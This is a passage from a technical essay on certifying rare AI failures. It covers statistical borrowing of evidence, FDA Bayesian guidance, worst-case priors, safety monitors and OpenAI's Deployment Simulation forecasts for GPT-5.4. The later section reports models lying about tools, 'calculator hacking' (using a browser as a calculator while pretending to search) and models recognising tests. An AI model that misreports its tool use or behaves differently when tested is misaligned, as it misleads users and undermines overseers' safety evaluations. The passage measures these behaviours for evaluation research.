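Fauvel and colleagues recommend a weight of no more than 0.25 for the power prior and 0.1 to 0.3 for the robust mixture, well below the 0.55 required for the belimumab conclusion. In the crisis example, a power prior with a weight of 0.25 gives an upper bound of 1.1%, and a mixture with a weight of 0.3 on the source gives a 92% probability that the rate is below 1%. The developer would narrowly miss the certificate with either prior. The developer would get it with the recommended commensurate prior, because under that prior the source and target odds usually differ by less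 than a factor of two.

These settings come from trials that compared two treatments and had many responding patients, so they are at best a rough guide to rare failures of an AI model. Fauvel and colleagues also warn that a setting suited to one measure of effect may not suit another. They conclude that external evidence of similarity should justify the choice of method, and a developer with 20 clean cases has little other basis for that choice.

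## What borrowing costs in false approvals

In the simulations by Fauvel and colleagues, borrowing rarely gave a trial noticeably more power than an analysis without borrowing that had the same false positive rate. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves that in many common kinds of trial no method of borrowing can achieve such a gain. The proof also shows how many target cases a certificate needs to be reliable whatever the true failure rate is.

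### Forty children

In one example, 12 of 40 adults have responded to a drug, and investigators plan to give it to 40 children. A response rate of 20% or less would not justify using the drug.

The *type I error rate* is the chance of approving the drug if the true response rate in children is only 20%. *Power* is the chance of approving it if the true rate is higher, such as 30%. *Strict type I error control* means keeping the error rate at or below a set level, here 5%, no matter how much the children differ from the adults.

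Without the adult data, the investigators can approve the drug if at least 13 children respond. If the true rate is 20%, the chance of 13 or more responders is 4.3% and the chance of 12 or more is 8.8%, so 13 is the lowest threshold that meets the 5% level. A Bayesian analyst who starts with almost no prior information and requires a 95% probability that the rate exceeds 20% gets the same threshold. Thirteen responders give a probability of 97.1%, and 12 give 93.8%.

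Borrowing lowers the threshold for approval. With a power prior that counts each adult as half a child, 12 responders give a probability of 96.9%, which is enough. Some methods that adapt to the data lower the threshold to 11 responders.

| Method | Responders needed | Approval if the true rate is 20% | Approval if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Power prior with a weight of 0.5, or hierarchical model | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
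| Power prior with an estimated weight, robust mixture prior, or test-then-pool | 11 | 16.1% | 69% |

The text of the paper gives 12 for the robust mixture prior, but its table of probabilities shows that 11 responders already give 95.7%.

Borrowing raises the power from 42% to as much as 69%. But the investigators could get the same power and error rate by ignoring the adults and lowering the threshold to 11.

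### Why no borrowing rule can do better

The proof takes four steps.

1. When the children's trial begins, the adult result is already fixed at 12 out of 40. Whatever a borrowing method does with that result, the decision now depends only on how many children respond. Any method therefore amounts to a list of the numbers, from 0 to 40, that lead to approval.
2. The type I error rate is the total probability of the numbers on the list when the true response rate is 20%. The power at 30% is the total probability of the same numbers when the true rate is 30%.
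3. Higher numbers add more power for each unit of error. Twelve responders are 3 times as likely at a true rate of 30% as at 20%, and 16 responders are 27 times as likely. The ratio rises with every extra responder, and it does so for any true rate above 20%.
4. The best list therefore starts at 40 and works down until adding the next number would take the error rate above 5%. It stops at 13.

The resulting test is *uniformly most powerful*, which means that no test with an equally low error rate has more power at any response rate above 20%. This includes borrowing methods, so borrowing cannot increase power without raising the error rate.

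Analysts can restore strict control by requiring a higher posterior probability, between 97% and 99% depending on the method. For every method in the table, this moves the threshold back to 13 and removes the extra power.

Other statisticians had already proved this for methods that borrow a fixed amount. It also applies to adaptive methods, which discard the adult data when the children respond differently, because an ineffective drug can produce a good result by luck. If the true response rate in children is 20%, exactly 12 of the 40 will still respond in about 4% of trials. That result matches the adult rate, so an adaptive method borrows heavily in those trials, where borrowing does harm.

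Some adaptive rules lose power when analysts try to correct the error rate. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues construct an extreme example, which uses data from 100 adults, 30 of whom responded, but only if the children's response rate is also exactly 30%. To keep this rule's error rate below 5%, analysts would have to approve the drug if 12 children respond, reject it if 13, 14 or 15 do, and approve it if 16 or more do. If the true response rate is 30%, the rule's power is only 25%.

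The theorem also applies to many comparisons between two groups, provided the test approves effective drugs at least as often as ineffective ones. A developer who must strictly control the error rate therefore cannot use old data to gain power when comparing two model versions either.

### The 299 cases again

To decide whether to issue a certificate, the developer counts failures instead of responders. Zero failures is the best possible result, so any sensible rule that ever issues a certificate must issue one when there are no failures. The zero-failure bound therefore applies to every such rule.

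That bound doesn't depend on the source data. Suppose the chance of wrongly certifying that the failure rate is below 1% must stay under 5%, whatever the true failure rates are. The developer then needs 299 clean target cases, whether the model has passed a thousand related conversations or ten million. With only 20 target cases, the best rule that meets the 5% requirement would certify about 6% of clean records, chosen at random.

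In the previous section's example, the developer had 1,000 clean source conversations and 20 target conversations. The table gives the chance that a model receives the 1% certificate under two of that section's methods.

| True failure rate in the target | 299 target cases, no borrowing | 20 target cases, robust mixture (0.8 on the source) | 20 target cases, power prior (weight 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
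| 0.1% | 74% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 82% | 98% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 67% | 94% |
| 5% | under 0.1% | 36% | 74% |

The power prior does worst because it would lead to a certificate even after one failure in the 20 target cases. The borrowed evidence counts as 500 clean cases, and one failure in about 520 cases still gives a 97% probability that the failure rate is below 1%.

A model that fails in 0.1% of cases is much more likely to get the certificate with 20 target cases and a borrowed prior than with 299 target cases alone. But with the borrowed prior, a model that fails in 5% of cases, five times the 1% limit, also has a good chance of getting it.

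### Whether the worst case is the right standard

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues conclude that investigators who want to borrow have to give up strict type I error control, but not that investigators should stop borrowing. A drug has only one true response rate in children, and if that rate is close to the adult one, borrowing makes the final decision more accurate. In their view, the main question is whether the prior information can be trusted. They also note that the FDA has accepted historical controls in some epilepsy trials, where the type I error rate could in principle reach 100%.

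One alternative is to average the error rate over a prior, so that implausible cases count for little. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) used this average to compare full borrowing of control-group data with no borrowing. When the prior was correct, both had an average error rate of 2.5%, and borrowing gave more power at every effect size.

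The average chance of false certification depends on the prior, however. In the crisis example, the robust mixture puts a weight of 0.2 on a uniform distribution from 0 to 100%. Averaged over the failure rates above 1% in that prior, the chance is only 3.9%, although it is 82% for a model that fails in exactly 1% of cases. The average is low because the uniform distribution implies that most unsafe models fail very often, and 20 tests nearly always catch such models. If the failure rates of unsafe models were spread evenly between 1 and 10%, the average would be 37%. Calderazzo and colleagues warn of the same problem, which arises because a vague prior gives great weight to extreme values, and these dominate the average.

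Controlling the average error rate does not always reduce the number of patients a trial needs, either. In simulations by Murasaki, Ohigashi and colleagues (2026, *Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs*), an existing method that does this needed about as many patients as a conventional trial, or more. Their own version needed fewer, but its ordinary type I error rate exceeded the nominal level.

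Another option is to assume the worst case but limit how bad it can be. In *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Kimura and Tamano (2026) ask the analyst to state the largest plausible mismatch between the source and the target. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is a limit on the difference between the two rates. They subtract the largest bias that such a mismatch could cause, then choose the amount of borrowing that gives the test the most power in the worst remaining case.

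A simple version for the crisis example needs no target cases. With 1,000 clean source conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that the source rate is below 0.3%. If the target rate is at most 0.7 percentage points higher, it must be below 1%. Stating the transport assumption as a number is an improvement because others can dispute it. But 20 clean target cases provide little evidence of whether it is true. Kimura and Tamano's guarantee is also approximate and relies on a large target sample.

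### Allowing a stated amount of extra error

Calderazzo and colleagues propose fixing in advance how far borrowing may raise the error rate. They first work out which significance level an ordinary test would need in order to reach the same decision as the Bayesian analysis. That level changes with the results in the current control group. If it goes above an upper limit or below a lower one, they replace it with the limit:

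level used = the Bayesian analysis's level, but no higher than α(upper) and no lower than α(lower)

In simulations by Calderazzo and colleagues, the usual significance level was 2.5%, with a lower limit of 1% and an upper limit of 7.5%. The upper limit guarantees a cap on the type I error rate, while the lower limit restricts how much power can be lost when the external data are misleading. A second version of their method also phases out the external data as they diverge from the current control group. When the researchers adjusted several methods to have the same maximum error rate, theirs lost the least power. They say that companies and regulators should agree on the limits.

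A certificate based on one group of target cases gains little from this approach, because raising the permitted error means accepting a weaker test. Tripling the permitted error from 5% to 15%, as in their example, would reduce the number of clean cases needed from 299 to 189. Permitting 50% would still require 69. The developer with 20 cases would need a limit of 82%, which regulators are unlikely to accept.

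In their October 2026 reply, *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, Friede and Röver question the error rate that the method is designed to limit. Calderazzo and colleagues calculate it by holding the external result fixed while letting the true value for the control group be anything. But their model assumes that the trial's control patients and the external ones share one true value, so a very different true value would have produced a different external result. The highest error rates therefore occur only where the model is wrong. Friede and Röver argue that analysts who are worried about this should change the model, for example by allowing the external patients to have a different true value, instead of adjusting the decision threshold.

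The crisis example supports their diagnosis. If the source and target had the same failure rate, a model that fails in 1% of cases would have had only a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing all 1,000 source conversations. False certification is a serious risk only because the two rates may differ. The proposed remedy is to change the statistical model, which leads back to the commensurate prior. That prior gave an upper bound of 0.57% or 1.2%, depending on how much the developer allowed the rates to differ. The statistical model is the right place for an assumption about that difference, but putting it there provides no evidence for it.

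The theorem does not fully apply to basket trials. These trials test their groups at the same time, so the results from the other groups are not yet fixed when the trial begins. Sauer and colleagues show that in general no uniformly most powerful test exists in this setting. Borrowing can then increase power in some scenarios while reducing it in others, even when the error rate is controlled in selected scenarios.

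Borrowing doesn't help with a certificate that has to hold in every scenario. Suppose a developer tests five kinds of crisis conversation together, and the model fails in 1% of the rarest kind but never in the other four. The other four records will always be clean, so the developer can detect the problem only by testing the rarest kind. Keeping the risk of false certification to 5% still requires 299 cases of that kind.

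### What the FDA asks for instead

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, accepts that the usual error standard may not suit trials that borrow evidence. That standard, which the agency almost always expects conventional trials to meet, is a one-sided type I error rate of at most 2.5%. The draft suggests that it may still suit Bayesian trials that do not combine sources of evidence, such as those that use Bayesian calculations only to adapt the design as results arrive.

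If a trial borrows outside evidence, the company and the FDA can agree to judge it by the posterior probability that the drug works. If that probability is 98%, there is a 2% probability that the drug does not work, and they have to decide whether 2% is small enough. Judging a trial this way is appropriate only if the prior accurately and comprehensively reflects the outside evidence.

They can also set the threshold by weighing the harm of each kind of error. Under the formula that Calderazzo and colleagues give, the developer would need a posterior probability of 95% if a false approval is 19 times as bad as a wrongly withheld one, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad.

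In place of a fixed type I error rate, the FDA asks for several kinds of evidence about the design:

- a prior chosen in advance, with reasons for using each source, reasons for leaving others out, and an account of any unfavourable evidence
- the chance of meeting the success criterion, averaged over plausible priors, including pessimistic ones
- the probability that a positive conclusion is correct
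- simulations of prior-data conflict, including the case where the drug has no effect in the target population
- the prior's effective sample size across the plausible range of results
- repeat analyses with other reasonable priors and different amounts of borrowing

The pessimistic priors matter a great deal for rare failures. In the crisis example, restricting the vague part of the robust mixture to rates below 10% lowers the probability that a certificate is correct from 99% to 92%. The simulations of conflict would also show the 36% chance of certifying a model that fails in 5% of cases. A developer who followed the draft could still argue for the certificate, but would have to publish or at least submit the 92% and 36% figures alongside the 99%.

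The FDA advises against using the rise in type I error to measure how much a prior contributes, partly because adaptive methods borrow less when the target results look unfavourable, which limits the harm from borrowing. This reasoning is sound for a drug with many responders, but not for rare failures, because a small set of target results will usually contain no failures and the method will then borrow more.

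The draft also relies on a regulator who can reject an unsuitable prior before the trial. A developer that certifies its own model would choose the prior, the threshold and the pessimistic scenarios itself.

### Reactions to the draft

Statisticians disagreed about how far the draft departs from the old standard. *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), on the statistician Frank Harrell's website, welcomed the draft for proposing purely Bayesian measures of a trial's performance, which it said the FDA had never done before. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), on Andrew Gelman's blog, called it discouraging at first glance that the first approach the draft proposed was calibration to the type I error rate.

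*Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that industry groups and drug companies wanted the FDA to state explicitly that they can use Bayesian methods for products beyond those for children and rare diseases. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization also asked when the FDA expects calibration to the type I error rate and when it is optional. The drug industry group PhRMA warned that heavy documentation could discourage companies from using even priors with almost no information. The drug company EMD Serono asked the FDA to confirm that companies may use Bayesian methods to analyse safety in later trials. That use is closer to what an AI certificate requires than most of the examples in the draft guidance.

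The American Academy of Pediatrics was more concerned about the relevance of adult data. It asked the FDA not to treat children as a single group, because these data may be more informative about teenagers than about small children.

The guidance still appears to be a draft. The FDA labelled it "Not for implementation" when it invited comments, and Wang and colleagues cited it as a draft in November 2026.

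## Worst-case priors and claims of being no worse than before

In the crisis example, the developer's confidence depended on the choice of vague prior, and no evidence favoured one choice over another. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this choice. The analyst states only a few beliefs about the failure rate, each with its own justification, and leaves the rest of the prior open. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the analyst reports the lowest posterior confidence that any of them gives. Reliability researchers introduced the method in 2011 and at first applied it to conventional safety systems, such as those that protect nuclear reactors.

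### One belief about one system

Suppose the developer wants to certify that a failure rate is below a limit *L*, and will state only one belief: with probability *b*, the rate is no higher than a stricter target ε. The worst prior that fits this belief contains just two failure rates. It puts all the systems that meet the target exactly at ε, where they are least likely to pass the tests. It puts all the others just above *L*, where they break the limit but are most likely to pass. After *n* clean cases, Bayes' theorem gives

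lowest confidence = *b*(1 − ε)ⁿ / [*b*(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − *b*)(1 − *L*)ⁿ]

The table applies this to a limit of 1% and a target of 0.1%.

| Belief before testing that the rate is at most 0.1% | Confidence in the 1% limit after 20 clean cases | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 569 |
| 50% | 55% | 326 |
| 80% | 83% | 173 |
| 90% | 92% | 83 |

The zero-failure bound requires 299 cases, so stating a prior belief reduces the number of cases needed only if the developer holds that belief with more than about 56% confidence. A developer with 20 clean cases can reach 95% confidence only if it was already 94% confident before testing. A small sample is no more informative under this method, but the method shows how much of the final confidence the developer had before the test.

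Nor can any number of clean cases support a limit stricter than ε, because the developer has stated no belief about lower rates.

### Miles without a death

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the zero-failure bound, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident before we can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe. An analyst who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

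A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues consider a stricter limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, again with 90% initial confidence. The formula above requires about 186 million miles if nobody dies, but one death raises the requirement to 3.88 billion, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The requirement is so high because the stated belief allows every car that meets the target to be almost perfect, and a death is strong evidence against an almost perfect car. It also depends on the lowest death rate considered possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile.

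The worst prior for one claim is not always the worst for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe this kind of conservatism as relative. In the crisis example, a developer who starts at 90% confidence and sees 20 clean cases might reuse the two-rate prior to predict the average failure rate, and would get 0.18%. Raising the failure rate of the unsafe systems from 1% to about 5% still fits the stated belief but gives 0.29%, so reusing the prior would understate the worst case.

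The method is also cautious only about the prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for correlation between test results and finds that an analyst who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing, because clean results eventually lower that confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records which don't separate missed hazards from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an analyst tries to use them cautiously.

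### Adding a belief about the change

A developer who changes a system usually has a long record for the old version and a short one for the new. Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper links the two records by adding the belief that, with probability φ (phi), the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. The same kind of belief can link one system's records from an old and a new setting, such as two cities.

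If φ is 100%, every clean case from the old system counts as one from the new. Smaller values make the old record far less useful. Suppose the old car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. At a φ of 99%, the new car needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old car needed from scratch. This is because the analyst has stated the strong initial belief only about the old car and can apply it to the new one only through φ.

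Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, state beliefs about both settings. Their August 2026 example concerns a self-driving car that has operated in winter and will now operate in summer in the same city. They want to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer driving scenarios, and they assume:

- 80% confidence that the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000
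- 80% confidence that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000
- 90% confidence that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate

They justify the 90% by the share of scenarios with adverse conditions, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer. This difference supports the direction of the belief but doesn't determine its strength. If the car were more than about 1.6 times as likely to fail in an adverse summer scenario as in an adverse winter one, summer's advantage would disappear.

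With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, the reported confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter (old) scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a summer (new) one.

The two confidence figures look too high for the beliefs as stated. The paper omits the proof, and the following prior satisfies all three beliefs but gives lower confidence.

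| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | The same | 10% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |

Under this prior, confidence is 0.827 without the winter record and 0.847 with it, so a worst-case method cannot give higher values than these. By the single-system formula, the increase is equivalent to about 160 summer scenarios. The ratio at which old cases substitute for new ones is therefore of the same order as the published ratio, although the confidence is lower.

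### Why the gain levels off

With the prior in the table and 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence peaks at about 0.858 after about 2,200 clean winter scenarios. Further clean winter scenarios lower it, and after 10,000 it is 0.755, lower than before any testing.

The first row of the table causes the fall. A car that never fails in winter is certain to pass 10,000 winter scenarios, whereas one that fails on average once in 10,000 has a 37% chance of passing them all. Passing them all therefore makes it more likely that the car is perfect in winter, and in this prior a car that is perfect in winter is unsafe in summer. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" effect.

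Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the effect with a stronger belief, which they call *unconditional improvement*. It holds that, however safe the old system is, the new one has a probability φ of being no worse. As the clean record from the old system grows, the lowest confidence in the new one then rises towards a ceiling. With *m* clean cases from the new system,

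ceiling = φ(1 − ε)ᵐ / [φ(1 − ε)ᵐ + (1 − φ)(1 − *L*)ᵐ]

This is the single-system formula with φ in place of *b*. Even an unlimited old record can only prove that the old system is safe. Only cases from the new system can reduce the remaining doubt about whether it is at least as good. With the values in the August 2026 example, the ceiling is 0.915.

The table for the single-system case therefore applies to the crisis example too. If a developer is 90% confident (φ = 90%) that the model is no worse in conversations about psychosis than in those about suicidal thoughts, 20 clean psychosis conversations give at most 92% confidence in the 1% limit. Certifying the limit at 95% confidence would take 83 clean psychosis conversations, or the same 20 with a φ of 94%.

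### Can anyone believe this about a retrained network?

Retraining a neural network adjusts numbers that the network uses for many different inputs. A change meant to improve answers about psychosis can therefore alter answers on other topics, and nobody can identify these side effects by inspecting the adjusted numbers.

More training does not always improve a system, even at the task it is trained for. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained the controller of a simulated car and tested it at five successive stages of training. In normal traffic it crashed 0.95, 0.50, 0.66, 0.54 and 0.29 times per kilometre, so the third version was worse than the second. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn that attempts to repair a learned system may just move its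 failure rate up and down.

A developer could try to base φ on past updates. Fifteen consecutive updates that made nothing worse would justify a φ of 94% for the next, by the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods. But the developer would have to know that each of the 15 was no worse in the target situation, and there are too few cases to establish that. Such a history also supports only the weaker form of the belief. It shows how often new versions are no worse than old ones in general, but not that this version would be no worse however good its predecessor was. With the weaker form, a longer clean record can still reduce confidence.

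A simple safeguard gives much better grounds for claiming that a system is no worse than before. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's records, and the developer adds a short program outside the model that blocks any deletion unless a recent backup exists. The program can only stop deletions, so any unrecoverable loss of records that happens with it would also have happened without it. Engineers can verify such a program by conventional methods, without understanding the model. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini use the same reasoning for an added safety monitor, and it supports a claim of unconditional improvement. The design or its verification could still contain mistakes. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong a safety assessment can be.

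The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because a safeguard for crisis conversations first has to recognise a crisis, and any detector good enough to do that is probably itself a learned system. Similarly, Bishop and colleagues think a simple, well-verified monitor could protect a vehicle with a limited task in a controlled place, such as a mine, but not a car in ordinary traffic. A safeguard can also cause harm by acting needlessly. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, and a person in distress may leave a conversation that switches to a standard message.

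Retraining a model that already has a safeguard differs from adding a safeguard to an unchanged model. Terrosi and colleagues gave every version of their controller the same conventionally programmed monitor, which braked when it detected an obstacle. They replayed each crash with the monitor switched on to see whether it would have helped. The table compares the second and fifth versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

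| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, the later controller crashed 26% less often than the earlier one, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often, because more of its remaining mistakes were ones the monitor could not correct. Across all traffic levels, an analyst who assumed that the monitor was as effective as before would have underestimated the later car's crash rate by 39%. These cars were far worse than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does.

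A developer who retrains a model therefore has to test it together with its safeguards, unless the safeguards work regardless of what the model does. The block on deletions nearly meets this condition because, if the model cannot get round it, it stops every attempt to delete records without a backup, whatever led the model to try. A detector that looks for signs of a crisis does not meet it, since a new version of the model may fail in conversations that the detector misses.

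### Growing the exposure in stages

When neither testing nor a belief that the system is no worse than its predecessor gives enough confidence, a developer can release the system to a few users and add more as it operates safely. This *staged deployment* has a precedent in aviation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that regulators certifying an aircraft need enough confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, rather than in the aircraft's whole working life. Those months then supply evidence about the next six with a larger fleet.

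Bishop and colleagues work out how fast the exposure can grow. Their measure is the probability that the system will handle a given number of further cases without failure. The analyst states only an initial belief that the system will never fail in the relevant way, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. The table shows how strong that initial belief must be to give 95% confidence in the next stage.

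| Size of the next stage, relative to all clean cases so far | Initial belief needed |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 50% |
| Equal | 82% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 10 times | 93% |
| 100 times | 95% |

With a belief of 92%, a developer who has seen 1,000 clean cases can proceed to another 5,000 and, if those are also clean, to another 30,000. Four such expansions bring the total to about 1.3 million. If the number of users is constant, two clean months justify another ten. If it grows steadily from zero, a clean year justifies only about another 17 months, because later months contain more cases.

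The confidence depends more on the initial belief as the next stage gets larger, and few people could justify 92% confidence that a language model never fails. Bishop and colleagues instead accept a belief that the failure rate is very low, but only for a limited number of cases. If the rate is at most one in a million, 10,000 cases carry at most a 1% chance of failure, so treating the rate as zero makes little difference. At 1.8 million relevant messages a week, the same rate would give an 83% chance of at least one failure each week. The method therefore suits an agent that only occasionally faces the target situation better than it suits a chatbot with a billion users.

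It also requires the system and its use to stay the same from one stage to the next. If the developer updates the model between stages, the old record counts only to the extent that the update was no worse, which raises the question of φ again.

### Who bears the risk of the first failure

In staged deployment, early users supply the evidence that protects later ones. In Bishop and colleagues' model, a single failure destroys all confidence in the system, which is a sensible response but comes after somebody has been harmed. Suppose the developer's belief is wrong and the system fails in 1 in 1,000 crisis conversations. It has a 37% chance of getting through the first 1,000 without a failure, and the next 5,000 would then contain about five. The developer could stop deployment after the first failure only if they noticed it, and they may never learn of a bad answer to someone in crisis.

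Developers might reply that the old version, or no system at all, would have harmed people too. *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an objection to this argument as applied to self-driving cars: a drug company cannot avoid the rules for a cancer trial by saying that patients would die of cancer anyway. The comparison with the old version still matters, because early users benefit if the new one fails less often. But the new version can do less harm overall while shifting some harm from one group to another. For example, it might fail fewer users with suicidal thoughts but more users with psychosis. Koopman and Widen treat this kind of shift as a separate problem in judging whether automated vehicles are safe enough.

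The developer can reduce the harm from early failures by making them recoverable. It can have an agent work on copies of the records, or delay the agent's deletions by a week. A clinician can read each of the chatbot's answers before the user sees it, which also makes failures much harder to miss. Clinicians could do this for the first 1,000 conversations but not for 1.8 million messages a week, so a widely used chatbot would have to run without this review long before its record was large enough to support a claim of a very low failure rate.

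## Evidence from earlier models, past traffic and other tasks

Every method of borrowing evidence needs a figure for how closely the source matches the target, and developers often have to guess it. OpenAI and several research groups have begun to measure it for language models, studying earlier models' records, past conversations replayed through a new model, public collections of conversations, and results from other tasks.

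### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI calls its replay method *Deployment Simulation*. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it on GPT-5-series reasoning models with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from the current model's traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
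2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade each reply for the known kinds, with fixed instructions. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

Real users supply the mix of easy and hard cases, so the developer doesn't have to choose it. The new model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests.

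The sample leaves out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data. If people in crisis prefer Temporary Chats, the replay will contain too few of their conversations. The replay also tests only one reply, and the earlier replies come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates, but a single reply can't show a model gradually reinforcing a delusion over 50 turns.

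### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

On 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day. They made the forecasts for two earlier releases retrospectively.

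The researchers compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases, or 27 changes. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts 7 (54%).

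Three of the 13 changes concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the difficult prompts. The test using those prompts therefore predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without those three changes, the scores are 9 and 7 out of 10. A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so the scores over all 27 changes are relevant too. They are 20 and 16.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies for some of the 20 categories.

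| Kind of failure | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
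| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three rows correspond to the target situations in OpenAI's October 2025 update. In all three, the previous model's rate was a better forecast than the simulation.

Over all 20 categories, the simulation's predictions were no better than assuming that nothing would change. They were closer in 11 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (one-sided p = 0.66). They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The simulation can therefore detect large changes, but it introduces errors where little has changed.

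This test also reveals little about rare failures. It scores each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed count, so common behaviours dominate the average score. The result for fabricated facts affected the average about 450 times as much as the result for delusions.

### What an earlier version's record is worth

In the same data, the new model's real rate was no higher than its predecessor's in only 13 of the 27 comparisons. In the crisis example, a developer with 20 clean cases needed to be 94% confident that the new version was no worse than the old one. Some of the differences are noise, and a change aimed at one kind of failure should improve that kind more often than a general release does. But the general record of updates doesn't support 94% confidence, so the developer would need evidence about the particular change.

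The 27 comparisons also help estimate how far to discount the old record. The typical change in the logarithm of the rate was about 0.85, or 0.55 without extremist content, where the counts are tiny. If we use these figures for the between-group spread, τ, the limit of 1/τ² means that the old record is worth at most 1.4 to 3.3 observed failures, however long it is. At a failure rate of 1%, that is 140 to 330 cases. Noise exaggerates the spread, so the old record may be worth more than this. But the models were fairly similar and came from one company, so the record could be worth less when models differ more.

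### Where the forecasts go wrong

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining error had to come from the replay environment, such as tools that behaved differently. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the simulation and the real service therefore mattered more than differences between old and new conversations.

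A developer can run this check before release by replaying the current model's own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives a median error of 1.2 for such a check. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 for the full forecasts in the earlier study.

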